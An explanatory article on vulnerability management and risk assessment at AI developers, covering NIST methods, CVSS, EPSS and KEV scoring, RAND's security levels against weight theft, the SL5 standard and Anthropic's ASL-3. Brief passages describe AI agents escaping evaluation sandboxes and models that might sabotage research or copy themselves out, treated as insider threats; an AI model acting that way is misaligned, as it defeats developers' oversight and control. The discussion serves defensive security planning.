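# Vulnerability management and cybersecurity risk assessment at organisations building advanced AI

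## How security risk is assessed and how flaws are found, ranked and fixed

Most large organisations practise vulnerability management, the continuing work of finding weaknesses in their computer systems, deciding which matter most, and fixing them or limiting the damage they could do. They also carry out broader cybersecurity risk assessments, in which they estimate what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, to decide where to direct their effort.

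Companies that build advanced AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, assess security risk and fix flaws under unusual conditions. Much of their value is in model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. They run those weights on large computing clusters that engineers constantly change. They also test AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, and some of these agents can find and exploit security flaws on their own.

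A vulnerability is a flaw in software, configuration or design that someone can use to break a system's security. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when attackers first use it.

### How an assessment combines likelihood and impact

Many organisations start from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines an asset as anything the organisation values, from a server to its reputation, and a threat as any event or circumstance that could do harm through an information system. Threats can come from attackers, administrators' errors or power cuts. Risk depends on both impact, which is the size of the harm, and likelihood, which is the chance that the event happens and does harm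 within a stated period.

The assessor first judges how likely someone is to start an attack, based on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. The assessor then judges how likely the attack is to do harm if it is started, given the vulnerabilities present and the safeguards around them. One lookup table combines these two judgements into an overall likelihood, and a second combines overall likelihood with impact to give the level of risk. In NIST's version of the second table, the risk equals the impact when the likelihood is high or very high. At moderate likelihood, the risk is one level below the impact if the impact is high or very high, and equal to it otherwise. At low likelihood, only a very high impact produces a moderate risk, and at very low likelihood the risk is never above low.

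People often shorten this to risk = likelihood × impact, and the table roughly follows that formula. But the entries are still judgements on a five-point scale, and NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise. In the table, a catastrophe that the assessor rates as very unlikely is a low risk. That is sensible for a harm from which an organisation can recover, but for the theft of a model's weights, the soundness of the low rating depends almost entirely on whether anyone knows that the likelihood is very low. NIST allows organisations to change the table.

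NIST treats the severity of a vulnerability as dependent on context. For example, a stand-alone machine with no outside connection is less likely to suffer a network attack. Attackers can reach some flaws only after exploiting others, so NIST considers it more useful to analyse a set of vulnerabilities together than each alone. An attack path is a chain of flaws, credentials and permissions that leads to a target.

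*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists four responses to the risk from vulnerable software: accept it, mitigate it, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, say) or avoid it by removing the software. "Mitigate" here includes both remediation and mitigation in a narrower sense. Remediation removes the flaw, usually with a patch, which is a change to the installed software. Mitigation in the narrower sense leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or limits the damage, for instance by putting the machine behind a firewall. Any risk that remains is called residual risk, and someone with the authority to accept it must do so.

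### The management cycle

The work starts with an inventory of the organisation's machines, the software on each one, down to individual packages and libraries, and how much each machine matters. The infrastructure team normally keeps the list, but it needs each system's business or research owner to say how important the system is. Inventories fail when they go out of date, and Souppaya and Scarfone reject the old habit of refreshing them with a monthly or quarterly scan. They think the realistic goal is a nearly complete list that automated tools keep current.

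The security team is usually responsible for finding flaws. It runs scanners that compare installed software with lists of known flaws, reads suppliers' notices, attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and takes reports from outsiders. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it once there has been time for a fix. Scanners miss many flaws. A scanner that cannot log in to a machine will generally under-report, and one that looks up known flaws will not find new ones in code the company has just written.

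Security staff usually then rank the results, with advice from the system's owner. Souppaya and Scarfone argue that a fresh risk assessment for every new flaw is not feasible, so organisations have to plan in advance to make these decisions easy. They recommend sorting machines into maintenance groups with similar needs. Each group gets a plan for routine patching, for emergency patching, for emergency mitigation when no patch exists yet, and for machines that cannot be patched. Ranking most often goes wrong when a team sorts flaws by severity score alone.

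The engineers who operate a system fix its flaws, and people disagree about how soon they should patch. Patching early gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but testing first lowers the chance that the patch breaks something. One compromise is to patch a few "canary" machines and widen the rollout if they keep working, which can take minutes or hours in an emergency. Routine patches get delayed because they interrupt work and aren't urgent. This makes later emergencies harder to handle, since an emergency patch may depend on all the earlier ones that nobody installed.

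Fixes are best verified by automated checks or by someone other than the engineer who applied them. A patch may not take effect until the system restarts, and restoring a backup can bring back the old version. A team that closes the ticket as soon as the patch is installed will miss both problems.

Some flaws will stay open past their deadline. Each exception needs a written reason, an owner senior enough to accept the residual risk, and a review date, because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent without one.

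A single percentage is a poor way for managers to measure how well the cycle is working. If 10% of machines lack a patch, that might be a serious lapse or a reasonable choice, depending on which machines they are. Souppaya and Scarfone break the figures down by the importance of both the flaw and the machine. In their hypothetical example, the median time to fix is 5.1 days for critical flaws on the most important machines and 75.2 days for minor flaws on the least important.

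### What CVE, CVSS, EPSS and KEV measure

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists publicly known vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, adds severity scores and product details. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) counted 39,917 CVEs that appeared in the NVD between 17 March and 31 December 2025.

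The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, owns it. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10:

- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
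- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 when the loss is high and 0 when there is none. A flaw that anyone can attack over a network, without special conditions, a login or help from a victim, has an exploitability of 3.89. If the attacker gains complete control, the impact part is 5.87 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker can read everything but cannot alter or stop anything, the impact part is 3.60 and the score is 7.5.

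That formula does not account for whether anyone is attacking, where the machine is or what it holds. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for an organisation's circumstances, but the NVD does not supply them, so each organisation has to work them out for itself. CMS, the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, quotes FIRST's warning that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk".

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the scores daily using data such as the vendor, the age of the flaw, online mentions and public exploit code. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues explain in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) that EPSS ignores an organisation's own defences and the harm an exploit would do. It also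 scores only vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier, which matters a good deal for a company that writes much of its own code. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, raised this limit in a critique of the system's second version.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to have used and for which a patch or other mitigation exists. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that a listing usually requires credible evidence from government, industry or open sources. A CISA directive of November 2021 gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, though both the patching rules and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) changed in 2026. A flaw missing from the catalogue may still have been exploited, because plenty of exploitation goes undocumented.

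A flaw's severity is an unreliable guide to whether attackers exploit it. *KEVGraph* (2026), a study of flaws in packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, counts 186 vulnerabilities with CVSS severity scores above 8.0 that are not in the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws. Three packages that are in KEV score below 7.0. Ranking flaws by severity can also mean fixing many more of them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version of the EPSS system for predicting exploitation, compares two ways of catching about 82% of exploited flaws. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more means fixing 58.1% of all published CVEs, compared with 7.3% for everything above an EPSS score of 0.088.

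EPSS did less well in later tests. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication, picked the top 5% by each system, and counted how many of the picks entered KEV over the following 180 days. For flaws published in 2025, EPSS's picks included 16 of the 40 that entered KEV, and CVSS's included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, CVSS's picks included 4 of 11 and EPSS's 3, too few cases to show which system is better. Both systems missed more than half in both periods. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of CVSS's 1,919 picks were tied at exactly 9.8, and order of publication was used to choose among the tied flaws. FIRST began publishing a fifth version of EPSS on 15 June 2026, so none of the scores in these tests come from it.

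Koscinski and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of the known exploited flaws they examined ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them. This is evidence against waiting for a 50% score before acting, but much weaker evidence against using EPSS to rank flaws. Only about one in a thousand of the flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group went on to be listed, so a scoring system should give nearly all flaws low probabilities, and it can still rank them usefully.

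Scores can also change a lot after a flaw is published. Seven days after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, the NVD's own CVSS score was 8.8 and the EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March 2026. A team that ranked it only in the first week would soon have been relying on outdated scores.

These measures are best used in sequence, starting with evidence of real exploitation. FIRST itself advises that such evidence overrides any EPSS score, as quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*. EPSS then helps to order the remaining vulnerabilities, and CVSS indicates how bad a successful attack could be. *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) adds how critical the machine is, how exposed it is to the network, and what depends on it, none of which public scores contain.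 CISA also uses a decision tree called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). It combines the state of exploitation, the technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, and the effect on the organisation's mission and the public, and assigns one of four labels, from "Track" to "Act", rather than a total score.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer learns of two flaws at the same time. One is on an isolated test machine and has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.4%. The other is on a gateway that controls access to stored weights and has a CVSS score of 7.5 and an EPSS score of 60%. These figures are invented.

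| | Test machine | Gateway to weights |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| EPSS: chance that attackers use the flaw anywhere within 30 days | 0.4% | 60% |
| If they do, chance that they reach this machine and succeed | 1% | 20% |
| Loss if they succeed | $20,000 | $100 million |
| Expected loss over 30 days | $0.80 | $12 million |

Ranking by risk puts the gateway ahead of the test machine, even though the test machine has the higher CVSS score. The guesses would have to be wrong by a combined factor of fifteen million to reverse that order, so it does not depend on the exact dollar amounts, which are more precise than the guesses justify. On NIST's scales, the test machine is very low risk (very low likelihood, low impact) and the gateway is high risk (moderate likelihood, very high impact). The gateway's flaw may score only 7.5 on CVSS because it lets an attacker read data but not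 alter it, yet reading stored weights is enough to steal them.

Suppose a patch for the gateway is ten days away. The engineers let only a few internal machines connect to it, which cuts the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 2%. The expected loss over 30 days falls to $1.2 million, and the risk becomes moderate under NIST's tables. A named executive accepts this residual risk in writing until the patch arrives. The engineers patch the test machine in the next routine round.

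The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the test machine is isolated. If it shares a password with the training cluster, both the 1% and the $20,000 are wrong. If researchers use it to run an agent that can write exploits, a capable attacker may already be on the machine. An EPSS score doesn't predict what that agent will do, because the score reflects exploitation elsewhere.

### What an AI developer has to protect

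The inventory of such a company contains the usual laptops, mail servers and payroll systems. It also contains these:

- Weights and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that engineers save during training, so a valuable model exists in several places before it is even finished.
- Training clusters, in which thousands of processors share drivers, scheduling software and storage. A patch that needs a restart can interrupt a run that lasts for weeks.
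- Inference servers, which run finished models for users. They take requests from outside and have to hold the weights in usable form.
- Package mirrors, the company's internal copies of public software libraries. One tampered package can reach every machine that installs it.
- Evaluation sandboxes, isolated environments in which code or an agent runs without access to other systems. A flaw in the sandbox is a way out of it.
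- Agents' credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent read code, start jobs or send messages. Whoever gains control of the agent gains the same reach.

An AI developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way a bank can reissue stolen cards or restore records from a backup. Assessors therefore rate the impact of weight theft at or near the top of the scale and mostly debate its likelihood, especially how capable an attacker they should plan for. The research institute RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the capability of the attacker each is meant to withstand.

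Research code changes daily, so an inventory of the cluster is out of date within a month. A flaw in an internal training script has no CVE identifier, so it has no EPSS score and is not listed in the KEV catalogue. The company has to find and rank such flaws itself. Ordinary software companies have some of the same problems, but their experimental code can seldom reach so much valuable material.

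Unusually, some workloads at AI developers can themselves carry out attacks. In a standard risk assessment, the assessor pairs a threat source with a vulnerable system and rates the source's capability. An AI agent under test is both a program on the company's own machines and a possible threat source, and the test is meant to establish how capable it is.

### An early proposal for frontier AI

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was an early attempt to apply cybersecurity methods to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers stolen weights as well as the use of models to plan cyberattacks or develop pathogens. It starts from defence in depth, the principle that protection should not depend on any single layer. To check whether the layers cover enough,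 it proposes examining a developer's practices in three ways.

A functional approach lists the kinds of activity an organisation must carry out, such as governance or protection against insiders, and links each to an outcome. It helps identify duties that span the whole company but is weak at showing which matter most. A lifecycle approach assigns safety and security work to each stage of building and running a model, and encourages doing more of it early. It can miss work that doesn't belong to a particular stage. A threat-based approach starts with the methods attackers use or could plausibly use, and chooses defences against them.

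Ee and colleagues advise starting with the functional framework, mainly because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had already laid the groundwork. NIST's general security catalogue contains about 1,000 specific controls, but in 2023 it had no counterpart for AI. They also compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with the functional and lifecycle frameworks. They found gaps in risk governance, in pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and in monitoring and incident response after deployment.

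For the threat-based approach, Ee and colleagues wanted to expand ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and to add a companion catalogue of ways to use AI models against others. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox during a test fits badly in either catalogue, because nobody has attacked the model and no malicious user has directed it. They say the threat-based approach covers only adversarial actors, so a developer that relied on it alone would first have to decide whether its own agent counts as one.

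## RAND's assessment of who could steal a model's weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), Sella Nevo and five co-authors applied a threat-based approach to one asset, the weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best of its day). They tried to work out which attackers could copy the weights, how they would do it, and what a developer would need to stop them.

RAND focused on weights partly because of their value to a thief. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer knows,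 because they fill terabytes and most people who use a model never need to read the file. An engineer, by contrast, can memorise an architecture. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Sabotage of a model, theft of training data and misuse through the ordinary interface all fall outside the assessment.

### Vectors, attackers and scores

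RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from the interviews and the literature. It included a vector if someone had used it in a real attack, if several experts said it had been used in attacks that remain secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

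Many of the attack vectors are familiar, such as unpatched software, phishing and guessed passwords. Others include finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server, querying a model enough times to work out the weights from its answers, bribing an employee, and seizing the building by military force.

Before listing the vectors, RAND had sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has a matching security level.

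| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
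| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

Insiders have far less money than crime syndicates but much better access. RAND put both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

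For each vector and class, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, scoring it from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. They assumed the most capable attacker in the class and, in general, a victim with the defences of an average technology company, roughly SL1. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps had to follow.

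Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training someone to get a sensitive job at the company scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

RAND used these scores to sort defences into levels, first putting each defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters. By that rule, a defence aimed only at planted job candidates belongs in SL4. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, so the final levels don't depend on the scores alone.

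### What the five levels contain

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL1 a company mostly relies on good commercial products. It encrypts the weights as best it can, logs who opens them and requires multi-factor authentication at login. Copies of the weights may still be stored on laptops.

At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system and gives staff physical security keys for logging in. It either blocks copies that break these rules or regularly searches its network for them. RAND describes this level as current best practice applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

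The largest change for researchers comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer read the weights file directly. They work through an interface that runs the model but makes copying hard, through a server that limits how much data can leave, or in a sealed room with no network connection. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through the limited server, at most 50 to have access to the sealed room, and at most 20 to make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

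At SL4 the company no longer relies on software for its most important protections. It keeps the weights in a physically separate installation whose cables cannot carry data out quickly. It bans phones nearby and delays changes to the weights' interface by at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps data secret in a protected area of the chip during processing.

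SL5 requires either a completely isolated network or a purpose-built device that can run a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Armed guards must protect the site, and nobody may touch the system alone. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers matched to its level, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

### What each level requires of vulnerability management

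| Level | Time allowed for installing updates | How the company looks for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks on company devices, or a month where updating is difficult | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | Outside specialists attack the system; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | For critical updates, 2 days on personal devices, 7 on production systems | Constant test attacks; an elite outside team gets the code and staff logins |
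| SL4 | As SL3 | Own staff able to find important zero-days; regular attempts to smuggle data out |
| SL5 | As SL3 | A dedicated team hunts for zero-days in anything that protects the weights |

RAND offers these deadlines as examples. From SL2 upwards, the deadlines also cover firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, and a machine not patched by its deadline loses access. This is stricter than the usual practice of granting written exceptions. If a deadline fell in the middle of a long training run, engineers would have to restart from a checkpoint or patch the cluster in stages.

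The deadlines stop getting shorter at SL3. Above that level, the company gains more from having less software to patch and from withstanding attacks that use flaws it hasn't found than from shorter deadlines. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to break.

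At SL4, only approved applications may run on machines with access to the weights. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the review, because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would need a very large effort to secure these platforms or write its own.

RAND's security levels also differ in their number of independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking any one layer, and breaking one doesn't help with the next. The attacker's chance of getting through all the layers is then 25% with two, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. This calculation doesn't hold if several layers share a login system or a software library, since one flaw could then open all of them. So testers at SL3 and above attack each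 layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

### Following one unpatched flaw

Suppose a server that can read the weights runs software with a serious flaw, and the software's maker released a patch this morning.

An OC1 attacker has a few days and $1,000. Toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise probe for a wide range of known flaws, so the attacker needs only a ready-made exploit and a way to reach the server. Many victims of such attacks patch extremely late. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, used flaws catalogued between 2010 and 2012. Meeting even SL1's patching deadline of two weeks to a month would have stopped them.

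An OC2 attacker can exploit a flaw before SL2 requires it to be patched. RAND notes that attackers tend to exploit flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products within days of a patch's release, while SL2 allows 21 days to patch production systems. During the remaining two weeks or more, SL2 has to rely on its other measures, chiefly that staff can reach the weights only from inside the company's network. The attacker therefore looks for an easier machine to start from. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attacker started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which the software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier.

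An OC3 attacker may be an employee already inside the network. An outside group with $1 million can also buy a zero-day, since RAND found market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and a patching deadline doesn't help against a flaw that has no patch. The main defence at SL3 is to limit what the server can send out. In one of RAND's examples the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years.

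RAND's other example is much looser. It allows each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, although RAND suggests in the same passage that total output should stay below 1% of the weights' size, or 10 gigabytes. If software on the vulnerable server enforces the limit, an attacker who takes over the server may be able to switch the limit off.

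SL4 therefore builds the limit into the hardware. RAND suggests that the data leaving the installation each year should be capped at about 5% of the weights' size, so that stealing the full file would take 20 years. But a thief can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and still have a decent model, which cuts the time to 5 years. RAND also warns that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous, and stealing a quarter of the compressed file would take 15 months. It therefore advises engineers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, and to set the limit accordingly. With a sound limit, an attacker who completely controls the server can still fail to get the weights out over the network.

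An OC4 attacker will have other flaws to exploit. RAND stresses the difference between an opponent with two zero-days and one with fifty, who can defeat monitoring software as well as the server. At OC5, the attacker may also have tampered with the hardware before the company bought it, or recruited the engineer who installs the patches.

SL5 calls for disconnecting the server altogether, though isolation is also imperfect. The security company ESET has identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to enter isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks with automated leak tests typically record about 300 unintended communications a year.

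Patching this server promptly provides most of the protection it needs against OC1 attackers and much of what it needs against OC2. Against a state, patching mainly forces the attacker to use up a zero-day.

### How far to trust the estimates

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, which RAND describes as a "center of mass", not a calculated mean. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. In later rounds, RAND showed them its tentative scores and encouraged them to focus on the ones they thought were wrong. This catches errors efficiently, but it may also have biased the experts towards those scores.

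The experts agreed most about weak attackers and ordinary hacking, and least about states, physical access and bribery, the topics that matter most for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging these views gives developers a list of measures but doesn't show which view is right.

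Evidence from past attacks can't settle the dispute either. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its own assessment could well be too optimistic.

The attacker classes and security levels are ordinal, so SL4 is better than SL3 by an unknown amount. The feasibility scores are more informative because each stands for a range of probabilities. But a score of 1 covers attacks from impossible to a 20% chance of success, and under RAND's rule all of these are too unlikely to require a defence. RAND says the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A state that made ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its rule doesn't account for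 this.

RAND also gives different totals for the vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, with eight in the main text and "about a dozen" in a figure in the summary.

RAND's assessment covers only part of what NIST means by a risk assessment. RAND estimates how likely an attack is to succeed once a determined attacker attempts it, but not how often anyone will try or how much harm a theft would do. It also leaves each developer to decide which attackers to plan for.

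The scores also date from 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. If an AI agent lets one person with $10,000 do what used to take ten professionals, OC2's scores would rise, and some SL3 measures would belong in SL2. A company that completed the 2024 list for SL2 could then be vulnerable to the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

RAND acknowledges that the higher security levels slow down research. Many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying their inner workings, need full access to the weights and so break the SL3 rules. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical failure. The experts disagreed most about measures like these. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces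 would ease the conflict by letting researchers do their work without direct access to the weights.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply some of the missing quantities for a different problem. They modelled criminals and states that use AI to attack other organisations, not thieves who attack AI developers. But they use RAND's attacker classes, and their method could in principle apply to weight theft. For each of nine kinds of attack they estimate:

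expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how it would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Each estimate has a range of uncertainty, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to calculate a spread of possible totals.

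For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread widened as the test tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The models gave probabilities close to the humans' but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and they expressed more certainty in their answers.

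In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but argue that publishing numbers is still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree.

The same method would give very wide ranges for weight theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a panel expects between one attempt in ten years and ten attempts a year, a 10% to 40% chance of success, and a loss of $100 million to $100 billion per theft. The expected loss would be between $1 million and $400 billion a year. A simulation would make the extremes less likely. More precise feasibility scores would barely narrow the range, because most of its width comes from the number of attempts and the size of the loss, neither of which RAND scored.

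For now, RAND's approach is more practical for choosing defences than a numerical model. A developer can decide to withstand crime syndicates and get a list of measures without first agreeing on the price of a stolen model. However, the approach cannot show whether moving from SL3 to SL4 is worth the cost. A rough numerical model would at least show which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

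RAND (2024) considered SL5 out of reach at the time. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, and would probably need help from the national security community. It also listed eight urgent steps, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and hiring skilled outsiders to attack the system. Most were achievable within about a year, but frontier companies had not yet fully carried them out.

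*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. The first version appeared in March 2026 and was updated on 4 June. It contains 43 controls that add to or adjust NIST's general security catalogue, and is meant to protect against leading states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because a company has to plan for them years in advance.

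In addition to the theft of weights, the standard covers attempts to corrupt or disable models, and it protects research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models. It treats an AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat. A developer that follows the standard must therefore plan for possible attacks by its own agents, which RAND's five classes do not require.

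Hardware remains an obstacle. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024, but the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks. In 2026 commercial suppliers still excluded physical attacks from the threats they designed for. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also still depended on the server's main processor.

The SL5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the standard, wants AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The research training programme MATS reports that the SL5 team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level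 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly make poorly resourced attackers more capable.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended its method to the techniques and know-how behind the models. The report lists 44 attack vectors and five matching levels. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights because a short conversation can give some of it away.

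There is little evidence of how close developers are to each level. In the 2026 report, RAND writes that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. This is a cautious guess about the easiest levels and doesn't compare companies. Some developers have promised particular protections once their models become capable enough, but a list of completed measures would not prove that they had reached a level, because an attacker could bypass them by stealing one forgotten copy of the weights from an ordinary server. A much better test would be an attack by the outside team that RAND prescribes at SL3, which has the company's code and employee logins.

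## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and other rules that tie security to capability

RAND left each developer to decide which attackers to plan for. Several developers base that decision on what their models can do. The developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and judges whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer must meet a stated security standard before releasing the model or, under some policies, before training it further. This lets a developer put off expensive security until a theft could do serious harm. But the developer usually decides for itself whether the model has reached the threshold, what the security standard should be, and whether its own security meets it.

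Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

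### What triggered ASL-3

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards, on a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5. ASL-3 combines a deployment standard, which guards against misuse through Anthropic's products, with a security standard, which guards against theft of the model weights. The deployment standard is of little use without the security standard, because a thief who runs stolen weights on other machines avoids all the filters and monitoring in the products.

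The threshold that led to ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model reached the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger protection, and its policy required the higher standard unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It reserved the right to return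 to ASL-2, its previous baseline, if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than feared.

Anthropic could act on this doubt only because it had started preparing early. It had published a plan for the new controls in October 2024, and after releasing the previous model it decided to apply them to its next frontier model regardless of the test results. A developer that waited for a clear test result would probably have had to hold back the model for months while it built the controls.

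### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, some insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

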